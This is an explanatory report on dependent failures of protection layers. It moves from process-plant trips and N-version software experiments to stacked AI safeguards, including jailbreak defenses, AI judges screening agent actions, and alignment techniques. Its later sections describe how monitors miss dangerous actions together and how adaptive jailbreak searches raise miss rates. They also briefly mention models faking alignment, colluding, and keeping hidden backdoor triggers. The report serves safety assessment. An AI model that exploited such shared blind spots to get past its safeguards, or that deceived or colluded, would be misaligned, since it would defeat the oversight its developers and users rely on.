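| Credit trip 2 with a factor of 10 instead of 100 | 10 | 100,000 years | Evidence for the factor | Too optimistic if the dependence is stronger |
| Correct for timing only | 1.33 | 750,000 years | A look at the test schedule | Ignores shared causes |
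| Add a common-cause term | 10.8 | 93,000 years | An estimate of β | Only as good as β; ignores timing |
| Model the two trips in detail | 11.1 | 90,000 years | Drawings, failure data and a trained analyst | Misses causes left out of the model |

Partial credit is not part of standard LOPA, but the listed PFD of 0.001 for a pair of relief valves has the same effect. Both implicitly set a value for β. In this example a factor of 10 happens to be nearly right. If trip 2 failed on 30 percent of the demands on which trip 1 had failed, as it did when they shared a transmitter, the same factor would give trip 2 three times too much credit.

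Kenexis calls the last option in the table a focused quantitative risk analysis. The analyst builds a fault tree for the coupled layers and can still multiply the result by the PFDs of independent layers. Kenexis has often used this method for hydrocrackers, which are refinery reactors where a runaway reaction could release hydrogen and hydrocarbons. Instruments provide all the protection in these reactors. A fault tree for two trips may be small enough to solve by hand.

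### A screening procedure

An analyst can combine the guidance into four steps:

1. List everything that could disable two or more layers together, or start the scenario and disable a layer. The notes in IEC 61511-1 suggest looking at processors, input and output cards, networks, bypass switches and the process material. Primatech adds locations and people.
2. Estimate the probability that each cause has disabled those layers when a demand comes.
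3. Compare it with the product of the PFDs of the layers it disables. If all the causes together come to less than a tenth of the product, multiply. If they are of similar size or larger, model those layers in detail.
4. Add the shared causes to the product and check whether the scenario still meets its target.

The limit of a tenth is a judgement. It keeps the error below about 10 percent, which is small compared with the rounding of the PFDs.

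Human errors need particular attention in the first step. Bridges and colleagues point out that reliability calculations under the standards cover a trip's instruments but omit mistakes such as leaving the trip bypassed or miscalibrating several sensors. They think including these mistakes could lower a nominal SIL 3 trip to SIL 1. The same mistakes can disable two trips at once.

Suppose the vessel's trips have separate transmitters, logic units and valves. The list might look like this, with assumed probabilities:

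| Shared cause | Basis for the estimate | Probability that it has disabled both trips |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of compressed air | Both valves close without air, which is safe | 0 |
| One switch that bypasses both trips | Left on for nine hours once in ten years | 0.0001 |
| One technician who calibrates both transmitters | Gets both wrong in one yearly calibration out of 5,000 | 0.0002 |
| Valves of the same type | Valve PFD of 0.006 and β of 12 percent | 0.0007 |

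The total is 0.001, ten times the product of the PFDs, so the trips need a detailed model. Keeping each trip's PFD at 0.01, they fail together with probability

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

The vessel just misses the target of 0.001, with one burst in 93,000 years. Separate bypass switches would bring this to 102,000 years, which is too close to the target to rely on when the inputs are guesses. Using a different type of valve in one trip would help more, giving one burst in 136,000 years if it halved the valve term.

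The third step refers to the layers that a cause disables because the same probability can be harmless or decisive depending on which layers those are. Suppose solids plug the pressure connections of the alarm and both trips with probability 0.0001. That probability equals the product for the two trips but is ten times the product for all three layers, 0.00001. With one regulator failure per decade, plugging alone would burst the vessel once in 100,000 years, which is equal to the whole target. If the plugging affected only the alarm and trip 1, trip 2 would still work 99 times in 100, and the vessel would burst from this cause once in ten million years.

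A list of shared causes can also be too short. For similar trips, the list's total divided by one trip's PFD should be comparable to a β from failure records. Here it is 10 percent, which is plausible. A result below 1 percent, the lowest value that IEC 61508 offers for sensors and valves, would more likely mean that the analyst had missed a cause than that the two trips were exceptionally independent.

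### Setting SILs without independent layers

*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) proposes a way to set SILs for mitigation functions that share equipment. These functions limit the harm after an accident has begun. The analyst makes a table of which subsystems each function needs, then calculates the probability of every combination of working and failed subsystems. The analyst uses rules to assign a level of harm to each combination, then lowers the PFD of the function under study until each level of harm occurs no more often than its tolerable frequency.

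Jahanian's example is a fire in a road tunnel, which happens 0.7 times a year. Ten subsystems support five functions, so there are 1,024 combinations of working and failed subsystems. People die if automatic smoke extraction, manual smoke extraction and evacuation all fail, and all three need the plant control system. The company tolerates such deaths once in 1,000 years. Jahanian finds that automatic smoke extraction needs a PFD of 0.004, which is SIL 2.

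Jahanian does not calculate the result of multiplication, but it can be calculated from the inputs. With the final values, the three functions have individual failure probabilities of 0.004, 0.103 and 0.295. Multiplying these gives 0.000085 fatal fires per year, while the full calculation gives 0.000975, which is 11.5 times as many. The control system alone causes more than half of the fatal fires in the full calculation. If fatal fires had been calculated by multiplication, a PFD of about 0.04 for automatic smoke extraction, which is only SIL 1, would have been acceptable.

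The method no longer assumes that functions are independent, but it still assumes that subsystems are. The result would therefore leave out a fire that burned through the cables of several subsystems, unless the analyst added the cables as a separate subsystem. Jahanian recommends the method partly because it needs only a spreadsheet, whereas fault trees often require expensive tools and special skills. But the number of combinations doubles with each added subsystem, so 20 subsystems would need more than a million rows.

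In *PFD or PDF*, Jahanian (2025) questioned whether a probability of failure on demand (PFD) suits mitigation functions. If four of a smoke damper's ten modules open, the damper has neither fully worked nor fully failed. Jahanian proposed replacing the PFD with an expected degree of failure, an average on a scale from 0 (full success) to 1 (complete failure). Each function is weighted by its share of the mitigation, and the expected harm is calculated from the functions' weighted average success.

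One case study is a ventilation system for leaks of flammable gas. A leak occurs once in ten years and ignites one time in ten, and the worst loss is $250 million. The company tolerates an average loss of $0.1 million a year, so the average loss per ignited leak must not exceed $10 million. The ventilation therefore has to be at least 96 percent successful on average. Jahanian divides this requirement into design targets, such as an average sensor response time and the share of damper modules that must open.

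This approach also assumes independent subsystems, and its formula for harm largely leaves out joint failure. Suppose two functions each provide half of the mitigation and each fails completely once in 100 demands. The formula adds their contributions, so it gives the same average harm whether they always fail together or never do. That may be reasonable for functions that each save some lives or property, but it does not fit the vessel, where one working trip prevents all the harm and only joint failures cause any. Jahanian allows for other formulas and describes the method as a generalisation of LOPA rather than a replacement. Standards bodies would have to agree on the method before companies could adopt it.

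## What can be claimed when the dependence between layers cannot be measured?

If the vessel's two trips are independent, they fail together on one demand in 10,000. At one demand per decade, the company would wait an average of 100,000 years for one joint failure. To show with 95 percent confidence that the probability is no higher, it would need about 30,000 demands in a row without a joint failure. A crew can simulate demands on real valves, but not that many. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* reaches a similar conclusion about software. It argues that when failures have to be extremely rare, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to take it as given.

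Design faults are even harder to quantify. If someone chose the wrong pressure setting for both trips, the mistake has been there since the first day and does not build up between tests. It has no failure rate, and the record of its correction is little help in estimating what other mistakes remain. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* draws a similar distinction between hardware and software. Duplicating hardware that fails independently through physical wear can make it much more reliable, but the same does not automatically hold for software.

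But engineers can test programs far more often than valves. Separately written programs also share no parts and do not wear out, so they are an unusually clean test of the independence assumption.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this kind. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to read radar reflections and decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

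Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million test cases.

Six of the programs never failed, the average one failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, and the worst failed on about 1 percent. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. Summed over all pairs, joint failures were about 36 times as frequent as the products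 of the programs' failure rates predict.

Some of the shared faults were ordinary mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times for this reason. Another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed each of those times.

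Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this application and did not claim that extra versions are useless. By their figures, a majority vote among three programs lowered the average failure rate about 17-fold, from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of combining several program versions, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Because Knight and Leveson were parties to the dispute, their quotations may not show the critics' case at its best.

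The critics pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages that found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that independence is about whether programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA papers did not test this. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused joint failures had looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs, yet they affected the same inputs. An engineer who compares two trips and finds no common mistake has therefore not shown that they fail independently.

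Another objection was that the students had programmed casually and tested too little, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The best answer is a separate experiment led by NASA, in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. The team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson add that, in another study with eight versions, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures.

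The critics also thought the task was too small, because its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer specification prescribed the algorithms, which gave the programmers less freedom to write different programs.

For the vessel, the most important objection is to the definition of failure. A voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of its programs make similar errors, and otherwise it can report that they disagree. Knight and Leveson count disagreement as a failure too, because an aircraft still needs an answer. But a plant can often shut down safely when its safeguards disagree. Swedish railways used two signalling programs this way, turning the signals red whenever the programs differed. The experiment also counted a program as failing if any of 241 results was wrong, although only one of these was the launch decision. The factor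 of 36 therefore cannot serve as an estimate for a pair of trips, but there is strong evidence that separate development does not guarantee independence.

All these experiments used students. For a long time, the cost discouraged people from repeating them, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

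### Why do separate designs fail together?

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained such joint failures with their model of varying difficulty. Let θ(x) be the fraction of all the programs that people might write for a task that fail on input x. If we pick two programs separately and at random, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

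P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is the amount by which joint failures exceed the product.

Programs that rarely fail can still fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no program fails on 98.98 percent of inputs, and only a tenth of the programs fail on even the hardest inputs. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, almost 150 times the rate given by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. Eckhardt and Lee calculate that a majority vote would need 17 such programs to keep its failure rate below one in a billion inputs, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

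Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a similar model that Hughes published for hardware in 1987. Operating environments, including maintenance policies, take the place of inputs. Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which is enough. In the extreme case, every pump fails in a tenth of environments and none fails in the rest. Each pump then has a failure probability of 0.1, and the probability that both fail is also 0.1, whereas multiplication would give 0.01.

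The formula describes the average pair of programs, so two particular programs may well fail on entirely different inputs. An assessor, who has to judge a safety claim, can therefore expect some dependence but cannot calculate it for the pair in question. Testing improves each program by finding faults, but it may also make the programs more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

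### Using different methods on purpose

In Littlewood and Miller's extension of the model, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, an input has a separate difficulty for each of two methods, A and B, and

P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

A variance cannot be negative, but a covariance can. Suppose trip 1 misses 20 percent of the fastest pressure rises, which make up 5 percent of demands, and never fails otherwise. Its PFD is 0.01. Trip 2 works by a different method and also fails on 20 percent of a difficult twentieth of demands. The result depends on which demands those are:

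| Demands that are difficult for trip 2 | Both trips fail, per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|
| The same fast rises | 20 |
| A twentieth unrelated to the speed of the rise | 1 |
| Only slow rises | 0 |

In this model, mixing methods is a reasonable choice even when nobody knows which row applies. The average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, and expanding it shows that the mean of θA × θB is at most halfway between the means of θA² and θB². The probability that both layers of a mixed pair fail is therefore no higher than the average of the probabilities for an all-A pair and an all-B pair.

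But that does not give the assessor a number. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) say in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* that it is an open question whether engineers can make two methods different enough for a negative covariance. Even if they could, nobody is likely to be certain that a particular pair of methods has a negative covariance.

### From a belief to a bound

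Littlewood and Povyakalo became interested in the problem while talking to engineers who were licensing a protection system with two software-based channels, either of which could provide protection alone. The system was allowed to fail at most once in a million demands. The engineers claimed PFDs of 0.0001 and 0.01 for the channels, which multiply to one in a million. They believed these values were so cautious that the product would still be safe to claim if the channels were modestly dependent.

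Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this relies on pessimism about each channel to offset optimism about both together, without showing that the pessimism is large enough. They instead ask the assessor for the probability that the channels are "not worse than independent", meaning that their probability of failing together is no greater than the product of their PFDs.

The question allows for any amount of negative dependence as well as exact independence. Some engineers had told Littlewood and Povyakalo that they were 90 percent confident of exact independence, but this is a single point on a continuous scale, so it is hard to justify any confidence in it.

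Let d be the remaining doubt, and let a and b be the PFDs, with a the lower. If the assessor is right, the joint failure probability is at most ab. If the assessor is wrong, it could be as high as a, because the channels cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. Taking the worst value in each case gives

P(both fail) ≤ (1 − d) × ab + d × a

For the licensed system, a doubt of only 1 percent raises the bound to 2 in a million, twice the limit.

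Testing the whole system can lower the bound. In Littlewood and Povyakalo's first example, both channels have a PFD of 0.001 and the doubt is 10 percent. Before any tests, the bound is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the product. The system then handles 2,000 demands without failing. This would have a probability of only about 13 percent if the channels always failed together, so complete dependence is no longer the worst case. The worst case is now a joint failure probability of 0.00054, which is low enough that the tests could plausibly have missed it but high enough to affect the bound. The doubt falls from 10 to 3.65 percent and the bound falls to 2.06 in 100,000, a fifth of its original value but still about 20 times the product.

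### The vessel's trips

Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that trips 1 and 2 are no worse than independent. The bound is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

or about 6 joint failures in 10,000 demands instead of the claimed 1. The 5 percent doubt accounts for 84 percent of this figure. For other levels of doubt:

| Doubt | Both trips fail at most, per 10,000 demands | Vessel bursts no more than once in |
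|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 years |
| 1% | 1.99 | 503,000 years |
| 5% | 5.95 | 168,000 years |
| 10% | 10.9 | 92,000 years |

For an assessor who prepares for the worst, a 5 percent chance of complete dependence gives the same figure as a weak correlation of 0.05 that is known to exist. When two layers have equal PFDs, the formulas are identical, with d in place of r.

The vessel still meets its target of one burst in 100,000 years as long as the doubt is below 9.1 percent. However, any doubt at all pushes the bound for the two trips above the claimed 1 in 10,000. If each trip really had a PFD of 0.003, that claim would still hold with a doubt of up to 3 percent.

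Tests can also lower the bound here. With a 5 percent doubt, 100 demands without a joint failure would lower it from 5.95 in 10,000 to 2.9 in 10,000, and 1,000 would lower it to 1.2 in 10,000. But the vessel has one real demand per decade, so the crew would have to simulate nearly all of them, under conditions that represent real ones, including weather cold enough to freeze pipes.

### Are such bounds too pessimistic?

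Littlewood and Povyakalo admit that, before any tests, the bound may be too high to be useful. It assumes that if the layers are dependent at all, they always fail together. An assessor who could rule out a β above 20 percent would get a bound of only 2 in 10,000 for the vessel's trips, with the same 5 percent doubt.

Complete dependence does happen, though. In Knight and Leveson's counts, one program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on all of those inputs. Multiplying their failure probabilities would have predicted less than one joint failure. Among the 90 Virginia-Irvine pairs in which each program failed at least once, four showed this pattern.

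Littlewood and Povyakalo use the same experiment to suggest a realistic level of doubt. Of the 162 pairs with one program from each university, a statistical test rejected "not worse than independent" for 23, which gives a doubt of 14.2 percent. For the vessel's trips, that would mean up to 15 joint failures in 10,000 demands, and the vessel would miss its target. Even 14.2 percent may be too low, because 72 of the pairs include a program that never failed and so could not have shown any dependence. The 23 pairs are 26 percent of the other 90. Littlewood and Povyakalo caution that the programs were not comparable to a real protection system.

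For similar trips, the bound can be too optimistic, because it requires the assessor to be 95 percent sure that they fail together no more often than independent trips would. That is hard to defend. With the β of 12 percent that Hauge and colleagues suggested for shutdown valves, the probability that two trips fail together would be almost 13 times the product of their individual failure probabilities. Proof testing both trips at the same time is enough to make the belief false, since it raises the probability of joint failure to 4/3 of the product even without a common cause. An assessor who is instead 95 percent sure that this probability is no more than twice the product gets a bound of 6.9 in 10,000, only slightly higher than before.

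The bound is also lower when one layer is much better than the other, because the doubt multiplies only the lower PFD. PFDs of 0.001 and 0.1 have the same product as those of the two trips, but a 5 percent doubt gives a bound of 1.45 in 10,000 instead of 5.95 in 10,000. Littlewood and Povyakalo point out, however, that relying on one very good channel defeats the purpose of building a reliable system from modest ones.

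Littlewood and Povyakalo think the most plausible use of their method is to challenge other people's claims. A regulator can work out how small the doubt would have to be for a claim to hold, then ask for evidence that it is that small. For the vessel, the company would have to explain why its doubt is below 9.1 percent. Different sensors, different valves and separate test dates would be relevant evidence, but there is no agreed way to turn them into a percentage. They suggest calculating the permissible doubt for earlier systems that regulators accepted and that have since worked well, and using the smallest of these values for a new system of the same kind.

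Better records would reduce the need for such judgements. Littlewood and Povyakalo know of no system whose operators routinely record when one channel fails and the other works. In a shutdown system, once one channel has stopped the process, the other may never have to act, so operators may not be able to tell whether it would have worked. At the vessel, a crew could learn more by testing both trips against the same simulated pressure rise and recording each result separately.

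## Does the same error arise when AI safeguard failure rates are multiplied?

The same error does arise, at least for AI safeguards of the same kind. When two AI models checked the same dangerous actions in a 2026 experiment, the number that both missed was almost five times what multiplying their miss rates would predict. For a set of fixed rules paired with one such model, the number that both missed was close to the prediction.

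AI developers stack safeguards for the same reason that plant operators do. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth against misuse of its models and that OpenAI lists it as a core safety principle. A developer can follow that principle without claiming that failure rates multiply, but multiplying the rates makes a stack of mediocre safeguards look strong.

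### Ten techniques and one shared cause

Dung and Mai illustrate this with alignment techniques, methods of keeping AI systems from causing harm. If ten techniques each failed 1 time in 10 and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If they always failed together, all ten would fail 1 time in 10, which is a billion times as often.

Even a weak shared cause can make the lower figure far too low. Suppose each of the ten techniques fails 1 time in 10 overall, one event disables all ten with probability 0.005, and they fail independently otherwise. The shared event accounts for only 5 percent of each technique's failures, but it makes all ten fail together at least 0.5 percent of the time.

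| Number of techniques | Product | Probability that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0141 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0050 |

The total failure probability cannot fall below 0.005, which is 50 million times the result of multiplying the failure probabilities of all ten techniques. After the first three techniques, the other seven lower the failure probability by only another 15 percent. A beta factor of 5 percent sets the same kind of lower limit for plant equipment.

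Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, turns this floor into a rule for AI safeguards. SAGE is a proposed system for controlling the release and operation of generative AI, and it relies on several detectors of dangerous content. Let γ be the probability of an event that weakens all the detectors at once, and let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be their miss rates when that event has not happened. Then

P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × ...

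The bound assumes the worst case, that every detector misses during the shared event. A developer can use it to show that a stack meets a target δ only if γ is no higher than δ and the product of the miss rates is no higher than (δ − γ)/(1 − γ). If δ is 0.001 and γ is 0.005, no number of detectors is enough. If the developer lowers γ to 0.0005, the product must be about 0.0005 or less, which would take four detectors that each miss 1 time in 10.

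The mathematics is sound, but the inputs are assumptions. Eslamimehr expects developers to estimate γ from exercises in which testers try to make the safeguards fail, and to include the estimate in the signed record that authorises a release. The experiment in *SAGE* compares how ten commercial models answer 84 prompts. It does not measure how often detectors miss together, so it provides no value for γ.

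The bound also requires the detectors' failures to be independent when the shared event is absent. If some requests are harder than others for every detector, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software, the true probability can exceed the bound.

### Which conditions defeat several alignment techniques?

An engineer who suspects that two trips are dependent starts with a list of causes they might share. Dung and Mai made a similar list for seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The counts below come from their table:

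| Condition | Techniques it affects, out of 7 | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety, such as lower performance | 2 | 1 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Systems pretend early in training to share human goals | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Training on a narrow harmful task causes wider misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
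| Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
| Training for good behaviour generalises in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |

Three techniques fit easily into how companies already train models. One trains the model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI that follows written principles, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three can fail under the same five conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these techniques carries a high risk.

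They see more promise in combining debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering identifies and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. According to the table, the two techniques share only one failure condition, the dangerous generalisation in the last row.

Two more techniques, "Scientist AI" and iterated amplification, have the fewest failure conditions. Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, but it would probably be less capable than today's models for some time. Iterated amplification needs people to break each task into parts for weaker AI systems. Dung and Mai expect these drawbacks to deter competing companies, so they suggest public funding.

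The comparison is a set of judgements, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It includes no probabilities, so nobody can use it to calculate how much multiplying failure rates understates the risk. Some entries are also debatable. For example, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Alignment techniques also differ from protection layers in how they combine. Installing trip 1 doesn't change trip 2, but several of these techniques would change the training of the same model, and some may not work together at all. Dung and Mai cite one experiment on such a combination, in which Hubinger and colleagues found that three standard training methods together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave, so all three had the same weakness.

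### Rules and AI judges

Safeguards that check a system's behaviour from outside are closer to protection layers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested them on AI agents, which can run commands, change databases and take other actions. Each safeguard reads a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Yang compared a layer of 174 text-matching rules with four AI models acting as judges. The test set contained 1,119 actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block.

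| Pair | Separate miss rates | Both miss, predicted by multiplying | Both miss, observed | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) | 0.9 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) | 4.7 |

If one of these two judges had missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would do equally well. If g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, that number is

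ln P(all miss) / ln g

The two judges in the table count as 1.32 layers. The vessel's two trips would count as 1.6 layers with a β of 5 percent, and as 1.4 with the 12 percent that Hauge and colleagues suggested for shutdown valves.

The result depends partly on how to count actions that a judge passes to a human reviewer. The table counts them as caught, which is reasonable only if a reviewer is there to act on them, just as the vessel's alarm needs an operator. One judge passed 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a reviewer, and its miss rate rises from 1.4 to 9.8 percent if these count as misses. Under this count, any two judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules combined with one judge are worth 1.9 to 2.1.

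Adding more judges helps little. Under the stricter count, all four judges missed the same 19 actions. Multiplying their miss rates predicts about 0.15, which is too low by a factor of about 120. Adding the rules to the four judges reduced the joint misses from 19 to 2.

Improving one layer may not improve the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but a group of three judges had already caught every action that the new rules added. A LOPA calculation would still have applied the full reduction to the stack's estimated miss rate.

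Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.3 layers, about the same as pairs from a single company. The rules helped because they work differently, matching text without using a model.

Yang could not determine why the judges fail together. Some actions are probably hard for all of them, and this explains between 32 and 62 percent of the excess joint misses, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses. A shared mechanism may cause the rest, but the data do not show one.

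The finding that multiplication works for a rule paired with a judge is less certain than the finding that it fails for two judges. The table's example has only seven joint misses, so the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 percent, which gives an understatement factor between 0.4 and 1.8. Yang's statistical test did not establish independence, and the paper claims only that it detected no dependence.

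The rules also had an advantage, because their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and added rules after misses in another. In the third, they missed 53 percent of dangerous actions. Yang then tested the layers on 598 risky commands that another research team had collected. Every layer missed most of them, and the failures of paired rules and judges were only about midway between complete dependence and independence.

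### Seven safeguards around one model

Yang cites one earlier measurement of a stack of AI safeguards, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, August 2026). It covers seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The safeguards include text filters, probes that read the chatbot's internal activity, and a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers.

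Yang quotes correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 between the safeguards' failures, from the first version of the study, which Alotaibi and colleagues have since revised. They report that an earlier version could run the same automated search for harmful prompts against two different safeguards, making them look more alike than they were. The revised version uses separate random searches and repeats each three times, on 100 harmful requests and two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B.

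On Vicuna, the correlations between the safeguards other than the guard model now range from 0.488 to 0.646. The correlation between two searches against Vicuna with no safeguard is similar, at 0.620. Some requests succeed against Vicuna much more easily than others, with or without a safeguard, and Alotaibi and colleagues attribute 71 percent of the association to this. They find no evidence that any particular pair of safeguards shares a weakness.

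Multiplication is still wrong for these safeguards. Without the guard model, the other six gave these results on Vicuna:

| Method | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate failure rates | 14% |
| Count the requests that succeeded against each safeguard separately | 47% |
| Test the complete stack | 57% |

The 14 percent figure is the product of the six separate rates, which range from 65 to 75 percent. Most of its error comes from a shared component, Vicuna itself. With no safeguards, 74 percent of the requests succeed and Vicuna resists the other 26 percent. Each of the six rates includes this resistance, so multiplying them counts it six times. An analyst makes the same mistake in LOPA by treating one transmitter shared by two trips as two transmitters.

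Counting Vicuna's resistance only once means dividing each safeguard's failure rate by 74 percent, then multiplying the results together and by 74 percent. This gives 64 percent, compared with the measured 57 percent. For all seven safeguards, the same correction raises the estimate from 0.4 to 2.6 percent, close to the measured 2.3 percent. The corrected product works well here partly because the guard model accounts for nearly all of the reduction in failures, while most of the other safeguards have almost no effect.

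Alotaibi and colleagues stress a different gap, between 47 and 57 percent, and attribute it to interactions between safeguards that tests of one safeguard at a time cannot reveal. Chance may explain much of this gap, because a request counts towards the 47 percent only if it succeeded in six separate random searches. Even with no safeguards, two searches that each succeed on 74 percent of requests, with a correlation of 0.620 between their results, would both succeed on only about 67 percent. That 7-point drop is similar to the gaps of 7 to 9 points that Alotaibi and colleagues found for pairs of safeguards.

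Alotaibi and colleagues' method gives useful correlations only where the defences are weak. The guard model let through 3 percent of the harmful requests, which left too few failures to estimate a correlation. Llama-2 resists such requests far better than Vicuna, and only about 15 percent succeeded against it without safeguards. Its correlation between repeated searches ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable for a comparison. The full stack on Llama-2 did not fail in 300 attempts. Alotaibi and colleagues call measuring effective safeguards an open problem. A plant with two good trips has the same problem, because their joint failures are too rare to count.

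A developer cannot simply add layers to make up for dependence, because each layer also blocks some harmless requests. With all seven safeguards, Vicuna failed to answer 83 percent of the harmless test prompts, compared with 8 percent with none.

### Programs written and checked by related models

Companies also use AI models to write, review and test software. If the reviewer tends to overlook the mistakes the writer tends to make, the review removes fewer mistakes than the reviewer's average performance suggests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes this with the covariance formula that Eckhardt and Lee used for programs written by people.

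According to Ghanem, two preprints from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students, and both found that the programs often failed together. One, by Nogueira and colleagues, also proposes a method for assessing whether generated programs fail independently. Ghanem's summary gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

Other work that Ghanem cites also suggests that models share errors. An analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models found security flaws in at least 62 percent, and the models made broadly the same kinds of errors. Goel and colleagues found that different language models' errors are becoming more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, replacing each safeguard with a newer model could improve every layer but make the layers' failures less independent.

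Ghanem proposes measuring the dependence with the understatement factor, under the name "coincident-failure ratio." Testers compare how often a reviewer misses the writer's flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted. Suppose the writer introduces a flaw in 40 percent of tasks, and the reviewer misses 10 percent of the planted flaws but 30 percent of the writer's. Multiplying 40 percent by the miss rate for planted flaws suggests that a flaw gets through in 4 percent of tasks. The true rate is 12 percent, so the ratio is 3.

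This test needs far fewer cases than waiting for rare joint failures, because every flawed program provides a result. But it works only for flaws that the testers can recognise. If the specification is wrong, the writer, the reviewer and the planted flaws may all reflect the same mistake. Ghanem presents the claim that writing, defending and testing fail together as a hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured all three at once.

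IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, treats verification as independent if the organisation doing it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model. LOPA's independence rule has a similar gap when two trips have separate parts but the same technician calibrates both.

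### Where does the comparison with a plant hold?

The comparison between AI safeguards and engineered protection layers holds best for the causes of dependence. Eslamimehr lists training data, base models, definitions of forbidden content and infrastructure as things that AI safeguards may share. These correspond to a common supplier, a common design, a wrong specification and a common power supply. Ghanem adds the tools and instructions that a company uses to run its models. A developer could list these shared causes and compare their probabilities with the product of the safeguards' failure probabilities, as an engineer can for the vessel's trips.

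The analogy with redundant equipment is weaker for the demands on the safeguards. A person who misuses an AI system can look for requests that several safeguards handle badly, whereas nobody chooses when a pressure regulator fails. Alotaibi and colleagues say the analogy stops here because reliability models assume a fixed, though possibly unknown, mix of demands.

In the first maintenance example, where 5 percent of demands came after poor maintenance, the vessel's trips failed together in 5.75 of every 10,000 demands. An opponent who could make every demand come after poor maintenance would raise that rate to 110 in 10,000, but the product of the trips' average PFDs would still be 1 in 10,000.

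Yang's test included no opponent who adapted to the safeguards, so even the good result for rules and judges is an average over a fixed set of actions. Alotaibi and colleagues used adaptive searches, and their guard model's failure rate on Vicuna rose from 3 to 19 percent when they changed the type of search. They advise treating any estimate from a weaker opponent as the best case.

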